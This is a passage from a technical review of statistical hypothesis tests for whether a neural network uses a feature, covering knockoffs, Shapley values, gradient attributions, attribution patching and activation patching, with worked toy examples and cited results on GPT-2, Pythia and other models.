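*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The response variable was whether a film review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, and the procedure selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

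Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, since a test can fail to select a feature because the sample is too small or because another feature carries nearly the same information. The first claim depends on knockoffs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One of the selected features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian draw is almost never exactly zero, so it poorly imitates a feature that is usually off, and the guarantee requires an exact imitation. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% false discovery rate would be an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so the true share of false discoveries among these 129 features could be higher.

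The response variable was also the review's label rather than Pythia's output, so Pythia might not use the selected features.

### Conditional predictive impact

The knockoff procedure returns a list, without confidence intervals for individual features, and it needs many features to work well. Watson and Wright (2019) therefore proposed conditional predictive impact in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*. The analyst trains a predictor once and computes its loss on each held-out example twice, first with the real features and then with X (a single feature or a group) replaced by its knockoff. The impact is the average increase in loss, and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether the increase is larger than chance would explain.

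The null hypothesis is that the predictor's expected loss is at least as high with the real X as with the knockoff. This differs from conditional independence because it concerns one specific predictor. If X is informative but the predictor does not use it, X has zero impact.

An analyst can also use the network itself as the predictor. In the five-activation network, the output was y = a + c·d + clip(e, −1, 1). Let the loss be the squared error in predicting y. A knockoff of c can be a fresh fair coin toss. It differs from c half of the time and then moves y by 2, so the average squared error, and therefore c's impact, is 2. The same holds for d and e. Because a always equals b, the knockoff of a must also equal b, so nothing changes and a's impact is 0. By symmetry, so is b's. These results match the conditional column of the earlier table and also measure the size of each effect.

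### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing in 2021 to measure what a layer adds to a baseline. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer's activations. The gain is the second probe's performance minus the first's.

The usual baseline is the word embedding, the vector that a network assigns to a word before considering its context. The embedding of "run" shows that the word is probably a verb or a noun, but only the rest of the sentence can show which. Both probes receive this embedding, so a layer doesn't score higher merely by making individual words easy to recognise, as ELMo's first layer may have done.

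Conditional probing measures what a layer adds for a particular kind of probe, so a gain doesn't always mean that the layer contains new information. Every layer is a fixed function of the embeddings of all the words in the text, so no layer can add information to the complete input. A layer can still show a gain because the baseline contains only one word, or because the layer has rearranged the information into a form that the probe can read. Raskutti and colleagues give a simple example of the second case. Suppose X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and X₂ and Y both equal X₁². A linear predictor with only X₁ can do no better than guess the mean of Y, which gives a mean squared error of 4/45. Adding X₂ reduces the error to zero, even though X₁ determines X₂.

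### Shapley values

So far the analyst has compared each feature with a fixed set of others. Shapley values average over all the possible sets. They come from game theory, where v(C) stands for the payoff that a group C of players can earn together. The Shapley value of player j among n players is

φ_j = Σ w_C [v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C)], with w_C = 1 / (n × the number of sets of size |C| that exclude j),

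where the sum runs over every group C that excludes j. This is the same as letting the players join in a random order and averaging what j adds on arrival. For features, v(C) could be how much of the variance in Y one can predict from the features in C.

A feature can add nothing to the complete set and still receive credit. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. If X₁ and each noise term have variance 1, X₁ alone explains 1 unit of the variance in Y, X₂ explains 2, and X₃ explains 3. Any larger set explains as much as its last member in the chain.

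| Feature | Variance explained when added to the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1/3 |
| X₂ | 0 | 5/6 |
| X₃ | 1 | 11/6 |

X₁ adds no information about Y once X₃ is known, so the conditional null is true for X₁. Its Shapley value is still a third of a unit, because it gets credit in the orderings where it is added first. A nonzero Shapley value is therefore not evidence against the conditional null. In a simulation with two such chains, a Shapley method credited the upstream features and did worse than every other method when judged by the conditional standard. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, because X₁ is a cause of Y, and an analyst looking for the source of the information would want to find it.

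Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, worked out what a Shapley value does test when the response is a model's output on one input. Let X̃_C be an input that keeps the observed values of the features in C and fills in the others at random, given those values. For feature j and set C, the null is

f(X̃_{C ∪ {j}}) has the same distribution as f(X̃_C).

The null hypothesis is that revealing feature j to someone who already knows the features in C does not change the distribution of the model's output. There is one such hypothesis for every C. Teneggi and colleagues proved that if feature j's Shapley value, φ_j, is close to 1, then the expected p-value for the hypothesis that all these hypotheses are true is small. With many random draws, the expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φ_j).

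One experiment tested this on images of blood smears, using a model that detects infected cells. The features were the four quadrants of each image. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and the test rejected all eight of its null hypotheses. In another image, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each received about 0.5. For one of these quadrants, the test rejected the four hypotheses in which the other infected quadrant was hidden. The combined hypothesis was therefore clearly false, but the bound for a Shapley value of 0.5 is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, which provides no evidence against it. The experiment filled hidden quadrants with a training-set average instead of draws that depended on the visible quadrants, a choice that researchers dispute.

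### When the response is the network's own output

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, object that ordinary conditional independence is the wrong null for a model's output. The output is a fixed function f(X, W), so once W has a particular value w, X alone determines the output. If the output were independent of X, it would be independent of itself, which is possible only for a constant. So the null holds only if f(X, w) is constant over all the values X can take alongside w. In a typical dense network, nearly any change to X alters the output at least slightly, so the analyst knows the null is false before collecting any data.

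The conditional null may still describe something worth knowing. Raskutti and colleagues proved that, if X can vary given W and f is smooth enough, the null is true exactly when f does not depend on X (ignoring combinations of values that have probability zero). But an experimenter can test this dependence more directly by changing X and running the network again, and would probably care more about how much the output changes than about whether it changes at all.

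Burns and colleagues test a different null hypothesis. They take one input, keep W fixed, and redraw X many times from a distribution of uninformative replacements. Their null is that the original output's score (for example, the predicted probability of some class) tends to be no higher than the scores after redrawing. They compute the p-value as in the conditional randomisation test and correct for the number of features tested. In a photograph of two impala, a faster version of the test selected only the animal on the right. Replacing that animal sharply lowered the model's probability for "impala", while replacing the one on the left barely changed it. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one input, had selected only the animal on the left.

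The new null can be true for a feature that matters on every input. In the five-activation network, e is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and reversing it always changes the output by 2. If e is 3, about half of the redrawn values are also 3 and leave the output unchanged, so the p-value stays near 0.5. If e is −3, no redraw lowers the output, so the p-value is 1. The test therefore never rejects for e. A rejection shows that a feature's current value makes the output unusually high, which can help explain a surprising prediction but is a narrower claim than "the model uses the feature".

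Another way to avoid a trivially false null is to condition on less. In Teneggi and Sulam, in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the features are a few concepts that a user chooses, such as "stripes" or "tail". The models turn images and words into vectors of the same kind, and a concept's score Z_j measures how far an image's vector points in the direction of the concept's vector. With Ŷ for the model's output for some class, the three null hypotheses are:

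- Ŷ ⊥ Z_j: over all images, the output is independent of the concept.
- Ŷ ⊥ Z_j ∣ Z₋ⱼ: the output is independent of the concept given the scores of all the other concepts.
- Ŷ_{S ∪ {j}} has the same distribution as Ŷ_S: for one image, fixing concept j at its observed score as well as the concepts in S leaves the distribution of the output as it was.

An image vector in one of their models has 768 numbers, while a list has around 20 concepts. Many different vectors share the same 20 scores, so the output can still vary and the second null could be true or false.

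In each test, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets against the null. For the second null, each round compares the real concept score with one redrawn given the other concepts. If the null is true, the game is fair, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test rejects the null at the 5% level if the wealth reaches 20, and concepts whose tests reject sooner rank as more important.

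On photographs of animals, the tests rejected the conditional null less often than the marginal one, as expected when concepts overlap. Teneggi and Sulam also compared each test's top ten concepts with human lists of the animals' attributes. The marginal test agreed with the lists better, with an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed and spurious concepts) of 0.65, against 0.57 for the conditional test. The lists record what the animals look like, not which concepts the models respond to, so the lower score isn't evidence against the conditional test.

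### Choosing the other features

A short list of concepts makes the null testable, but, as in the marginal reading, a concept can still appear important only because it is correlated with one that was left out. If "fur" is missing from the list, the test can attribute fur's effect to "paws". Enkhbayar's analysis has the same limitation because it compared each feature with 511 others and left out 32,256. A selected feature might add nothing beyond what one of the omitted features already provides.

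Conditioning on a long list of other features can instead hide a feature's contribution. In the three-function network from the start of the report, the output depends on the input only through h₂. Given all of h₂, every activation in h₁ is conditionally null, however much it contributed to h₂. A full sparse-autoencoder dictionary is also highly redundant, because the encoder computes all of its features from one much shorter vector of activations. Any one feature can often be worked out from the rest.

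When two features are exact copies, such as a and b in the five-activation network, the null is true for both whatever the network does. Knockoffs can't help, because the swap rule forces each copy's knockoff to equal its original, so D_j is always zero.

Candès and colleagues regard such cases as unusual. In their example, Y depends on X₁ + X₂, and a third feature equals X₁ − X₂. Any two of the three features determine the other, so all three are null. Adding even a tiny amount of independent noise to the third feature makes X₁ and X₂ relevant again and leaves only the third null. This fixes the problem with the definition but helps the test less, because with very little noise an analyst would need an enormous sample to tell the features apart.

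A more practical reply is to test copies as a group. The activations a and b each have a conditional predictive impact of 0, but replacing both with the same fresh coin toss gives the pair an impact of 2. The claim is then that the network uses the information a and b share. Candès and colleagues note that correlated genetic variants tend to lie close together, so a stretch of the genome makes a natural group. A network's activations have no comparable layout, so the analyst must find groups by measuring which activations vary together, and the groups may change with the input population.

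## Local sensitivity: small changes in the feature move the output

In the five-activation network, we can't distinguish the activation a from its copy b by observation, but we can by taking derivatives. The output is y = a + c·d + clip(e, −1, 1), so its derivative is 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b.

The best argument for the local reading of "the model uses feature X" is that a derivative depends only on the network's function at one input, so a feature doesn't count as used just because it is correlated with one that matters.

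Derivatives also take little compute to calculate. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to adjust a network's weights, computes the derivative of the output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, whereas interventions need a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion components (one for each neuron at each token) for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

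Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the null of a zero derivative at one input from two stronger nulls: that the output is constant in X throughout some neighbourhood of the input, and that it doesn't depend on X anywhere. A nonzero derivative refutes all three, and the causal null too, since some small change to X must then change the output. A zero derivative doesn't show that small changes have no effect. The function x², for example, has a zero derivative at 0, but any move away from 0 changes its value.

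### Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

A saliency map gives feature j the score

|∂f/∂x_j|.

In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers display the scores as a second image. The score depends on the feature's units. If a network stored an activation at ten times its size and divided by ten in the next step, the computation would be the same but the derivative would be ten times smaller.

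Gradient times input removes this dependence by multiplying the derivative by the feature's distance from a baseline value x′_j, such as a black pixel:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∂f/∂x_j.

Integrated gradients uses the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, instead of the derivative at the input alone:

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

When the activation e is 3, the derivative is zero, so the first two scores are zero. Along the path from −3 to 3, the derivative is 1 in the middle third, so integrated gradients gives 6 × 1/3 = 2. This equals the change in the output when an experimenter replaces −3 with 3.

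Raskutti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took ten images of "0", the five that the network classified most confidently and the five for which it gave the correct class the lowest probability. On the confident images, saliency and gradient times input almost vanished, while integrated gradients still gave large scores. The comparison is visual and covers one digit, but the explanation applies more generally. If the response is a probability p, its derivative is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the log-odds. At p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the pixels seem least important when the network is most certain. Using the log-odds as the response would remove this factor.

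Integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. Suppose the output is the product c·d, both activations are 1, and both baselines are −1. The derivative with respect to c is d, which rises from −1 to 1 along the path and averages zero, so c scores zero. By symmetry, so does d. Yet reversing the sign of either one alone changes the output by 2. With baselines of 0, each would score 1/2. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature with no influence along the path always scores zero, but this example shows that the converse is false.

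### Concept activation vectors

A single neuron or pixel rarely corresponds to a concept that people care about. Kim and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018 to take the derivative along a direction that does. Suppose the question is whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher trains a linear probe to separate one layer's activations on striped images from its activations on random images. The probe's weight vector v is the concept direction. For each zebra image, the researcher then computes

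∇f · v,

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the zebra score with respect to that layer's activations. This is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images on which the rate is positive.

A meaningless direction could also get a high score, because the derivatives on different zebra images tend to be similar. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure with different random images and trains other directions that separate one random set from another. A t-test compares the concept's scores with those of the random directions.

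The test can miss a feature whose effect changes sign. The activation c has a positive derivative on half of the inputs, so it would score 0.5, the score expected from a random direction. The method also reintroduces correlations in the data. If most of the striped images show animals on grass, v may partly point towards grass. The derivative along v would still be correct, but v would be wrongly labelled as stripes.

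### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses derivatives to predict what activation patching would show. Let h be a component's activation on the original prompt and h′ its activation on a contrasting prompt. The estimated effect of patching in h′ is

(h′ − h) · ∂f/∂h,

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes supply h and h′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the derivatives.

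For the five-activation network on the input with a = b = c = 1, d = −1 and e = 3, the estimated effects of patching in the opposite values one at a time are −2 for a, 0 for b, 2 for c, 2 for d and 0 for e. The first four are exact, because the output is a linear function of each of those activations when the others stay fixed. The estimate for e is wrong, because patching e changes the output by −2. Sums of the estimates can also be wrong. Those for c and d add up to 4, but reversing both at once leaves the output unchanged.

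The problem with e also occurs in large language models, in a smoother form. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, gives each earlier word a weight. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one word's score s changes, that word's weight is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119.

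| Calculation | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact replacement | −0.878 |
| Attribution patching, from s = 6 | −0.020 |
| Adding the second-order term | −0.098 |
| Second-order estimate in five equal steps | −0.920 |

The ordinary estimate is about 44 times too small because the curve is saturated, or nearly flat, at 6. When applied from the other prompt, where the curve is steep, the same formula gives 0.840, close to the true change of 0.878. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same word depending on which prompt they treated as the original.

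Cancellation can hide a component's effect even when no single step is badly saturated. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If an estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the indirect effect becomes −0.99 and the total becomes 0.01, which is 90% too small.

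Effects can also cancel across prompts. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, but they define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect. As with c, the average of the absolute values can be large when the average effect is zero, so the estimate suits claims about individual inputs better than claims about an average effect.

### How many components the estimate misses

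The miss rate varies widely with the model, the task and the type of component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by patching connections between components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that scores from a similar method varied more, relative to their size, than exact scores.

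*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates with real patching on a name-completion task. For example, after reading that Michael and Jessica went to a bar and that Michael gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Jessica". The correlation between the estimates and the real patching results was 0.979 for GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, but 0.006 for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each word position separately.

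Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined which attention heads a researcher would miss by relying on attribution patching. On the name task in GPT-2, the method recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. One head known to respond to repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. On a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, the estimated top five heads overlapped with the true top five by only 70.1%. A short list can therefore omit important heads even when the overall ranking is good.

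Researchers can remove false positives by patching the components that look important. Finding missed components is harder, because checking every component would take the computation that the short list was meant to save. Kramár and colleagues therefore reverse the usual null hypothesis and assume that each component left off the list has a true effect of at least some threshold θ. They patch random groups of these components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. Rejecting the null for every omitted component supports the claim that the list has missed no component with an effect of θ or more. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which was false for c and d.

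### Corrections to attribution patching

AtP\*, the corrected method from Kramár and colleagues, addresses both kinds of error. For attention, it recomputes the weights exactly and uses derivatives only for the rest of the network. In the numerical example, it would start from the true change of −0.878. For cancellation, it repeats the estimate with the derivatives through one layer at a time set to zero, then averages the absolute values. This can reveal a direct effect hidden by an indirect one, but it needs a backward pass for every layer. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* found all but a small minority of the most important components, with less compute than the alternatives.

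Another approach takes derivatives at several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this method, called EAP-IG, for connections between components. On many tasks, EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than those found by ordinary attribution patching, although exact patching sometimes did better still.

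Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. With δ = h′ − h and H the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

δ · ∇f + ½ δᵀHδ.

They can also split δ into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
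|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well on names in two of the models but barely helps with facts. In Pythia, a single step more than doubles the error, because the change in activation is too large for the expansion to be accurate. Integrated gradients with ten points, computed separately for each head, gave similar results to the five-step method on smaller models (3.30% on names in GPT-2), but would have needed about 25 days of GPU time per task on the larger models.

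Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence about the heads and neurons they tested, but weaker evidence against AtP\*, which they left out of the error comparison because it works on finer parts of attention, where saturation occurs in the next step.

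Rezaei Jafari and colleagues change the backward pass instead. Their method, RelP, treats some nonlinear parts of the network, such as the scaling factor in normalisation layers, as constants. It raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. Other gains were smaller. The correlation for attention outputs rose from 0.395 to 0.569 in Qwen2-7B, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 0.979 to 0.962.

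The most recent correction combines derivatives with a few exact measurements. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a small sample of components and uses the errors it finds to adjust the other estimates. On a single prompt, the errors tend to share a sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on patching the components with the largest estimates. Each component also tends to have a similar error across prompts. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, the kind of task on which the second-order correction had done little. The two results come from different models and error measures, so they can't be ranked directly. The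 learned corrections apply only to prompts that resemble the earlier ones.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

An edge detector can outline the object in a picture without any knowledge of the classifier, so a saliency map that outlines the object can look convincing without explaining what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests to detect this problem. In the first, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compares the maps before and after. In the second, the researcher trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. In both tests, the maps should differ if they explain what the network learned.

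For a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Some popular methods gave explanations that did not change with the weights. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified gave different maps when the weights were randomized.

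A method can fail the check because of the images used. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, as did the ordinary gradient. Passing refutes only the null that the map is unrelated to what the network learned, so a map could change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

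### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an analyst can use attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

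Suppose an analyst wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model as feature j varies within a distance δ of its current value, such as rising and falling. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside this range and that the class of possible models is rich enough to join either behaviour to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second condition. Then every test that sees only the attributions at that input obeys

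specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis among models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among models with the alternative behaviour. An analyst who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1, and no such test can guarantee a higher sum than this guessing does.

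The proof constructs models with the same attribution but different local behaviour. For example, suppose a model has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 2. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x up to x = 1 and then falls as 4 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness gives both an attribution of 2. Yet increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The theorem therefore rules out inferring from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a zero attribution that the output is insensitive to the feature.

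The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients is wrong about any particular trained network, and it need not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the derivative at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and varied features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of the effect and whether the effect was sizeable.

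The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, since the gradient measures exactly how the output responds to them. In the experiments, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did better than integrated gradients and SHAP on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Because integrated gradients includes the model's behaviour far from the input, it avoids saturation but no longer tests the local null.

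*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that scores for single features can't capture some very simple functions of one correlated group, though scores for groups can. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct remedy of deciding what change matters, making it many times, and recording what the model does.

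## Causal mediation: the feature transmits an effect

"Uses" is a causal word. If a driver uses a map, a different map would have led to a different route. Similarly, a network uses a feature only if changing the feature would change the output. Defenders of the causal reading conclude that researchers should test a claim about use by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

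*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the quantities computed from it. Everything between the input and the output is a possible mediator, meaning something through which the input's effect passes. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. Both would predict refusals in the data, but interventions can help to show which one the refusal depends on. Mueller and colleagues expect the model to generalize much more safely if it depends on toxicity.

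Networks suit this approach better than patients do. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), a work on medical statistics, warns that one kind of direct effect (an effect that doesn't pass through the mediator) has empirical meaning only if someone specifies how to carry out the intervention. In a network, the experimenter carries it out by overwriting a number and running the remaining functions.

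### Total, direct and indirect effects

Quitting smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, and some of the benefit may come from lower blood pressure. Measuring how much means separating the indirect effect, which goes through blood pressure, from the direct effect, which does not. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992. Pearl adopted the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) but called the effect "natural".

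Let Z be a property of the input that changes from z₀ to z₁, and let M be the mediator. M(z) is the value that M takes when Z = z, and Y(z, m) is the output when the experimenter sets Z to z and M to m. For one input, with everything else about it unchanged, the three effects are:

total effect = Y(z₁, M(z₁)) − Y(z₀, M(z₀))

natural direct effect = Y(z₁, M(z₀)) − Y(z₀, M(z₀))

natural indirect effect = Y(z₀, M(z₁)) − Y(z₀, M(z₀))

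To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original input and setting the mediator to the value it would have had if the input had changed. Averaging each effect over inputs gives the corresponding population effect.

In the five-activation network, a and b both equal Z, and the output is y = a + c·d + clip(e, −1, 1). For an input with C = D = E = 1, changing Z from −1 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, so the total effect is 2. If Z stays at −1, setting only a to 1 also raises the output to 3, while setting only b to 1 leaves it at 1.

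| Mediator | Total effect of Z | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the same whatever C, D and E are. All of Z's effect passes through a and none through b, although the two activations are equal on every input. The indirect effect is also nonzero only if the input changes the mediator and the mediator changes the output.

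In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, as they always do in a linear model. In a nonlinear model they need not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0, and aspirin alone does nothing, the total effect of the drug is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the drug does not work without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because the patient does not recover on aspirin alone. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect of the change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For this patient, the indirect effect of the reverse change is the effect of continuing the drug but taking away the aspirin. This lowers recovery from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

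Measuring these effects in people is difficult. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that an experimenter would have to test the same patients with and without the treatment to learn how much aspirin each would take. Some effects along a single chain of causes can't be worked out from data on separate individuals, even under strong assumptions. In a neural network, a researcher can measure all of these effects with only a few extra runs.

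### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is the usual way to measure an indirect effect in a language model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with three runs:

1. Choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt).
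2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save, or cache, its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved value and let the later components respond.
5. Compare the outputs of the two corrupted runs with a chosen metric.
6. Repeat for every component of interest, and average over many pairs of prompts.

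If z₀ stands for the corrupted prompt and z₁ for the clean one, step 5 gives the natural indirect effect.

A common metric is the logit difference, LD. A logit is the score the model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities, and here LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect as

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

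so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the component scores 6/8 = 0.75.

Other metrics can rank the same components differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the logit for "Rome" and so appear to help "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics.

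The second prompt determines which feature the experiment tests. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could take activations from "The Louvre is in" to pick out components that handle the landmark. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out components that handle the language. In either experiment, a component with the same activations on both prompts would show no effect, even if the model can't answer without it.

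Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, instead of replacing the words. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues credit Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with popularizing this approach for language models. Vig and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses between "he" and "she" after a prompt such as "The nurse said that". Their response variable was the ratio

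y = probability of "he" / probability of "she",

with the less stereotypical pronoun on top. The intervention on the input replaced "nurse" with "man".

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 for GPT-2 Small and 0.12 for the same network with random weights. Training therefore produced the effect, but not all of it is bias. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because it should favour "he" after "man".

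To find the mediators, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" and set selected neurons to the values they take on "man". About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of changing all of them. In GPT-2 Small, however, the effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the neurons were changed together. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Much of it could come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each multiplied y by 1.05, independently of the others, their separate effects would add up to 5 and their joint effect would be about 130. The logarithm of y is a logit difference, and on that scale the separate effects of such neurons would add up to their joint effect.

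A second experiment tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 Small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the six heads the search selected first were in two middle layers. Unlike the neurons' effects, the heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, with a gap of at most 11.3% across the GPT-2 models.

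Before testing the ten heads, Vig and colleagues removed the sentences whose total effect was negative and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 Small and roughly doubled the average total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. The finding that the ten heads account for the bias therefore applies only to sentences where the model was already known to show it.

### Sufficiency and necessity

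The patching procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether the component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. A component can therefore pass either test without passing the other.

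The simplest examples are two small circuits in which components A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| The output is on if | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both on | no effect | turns the output off |
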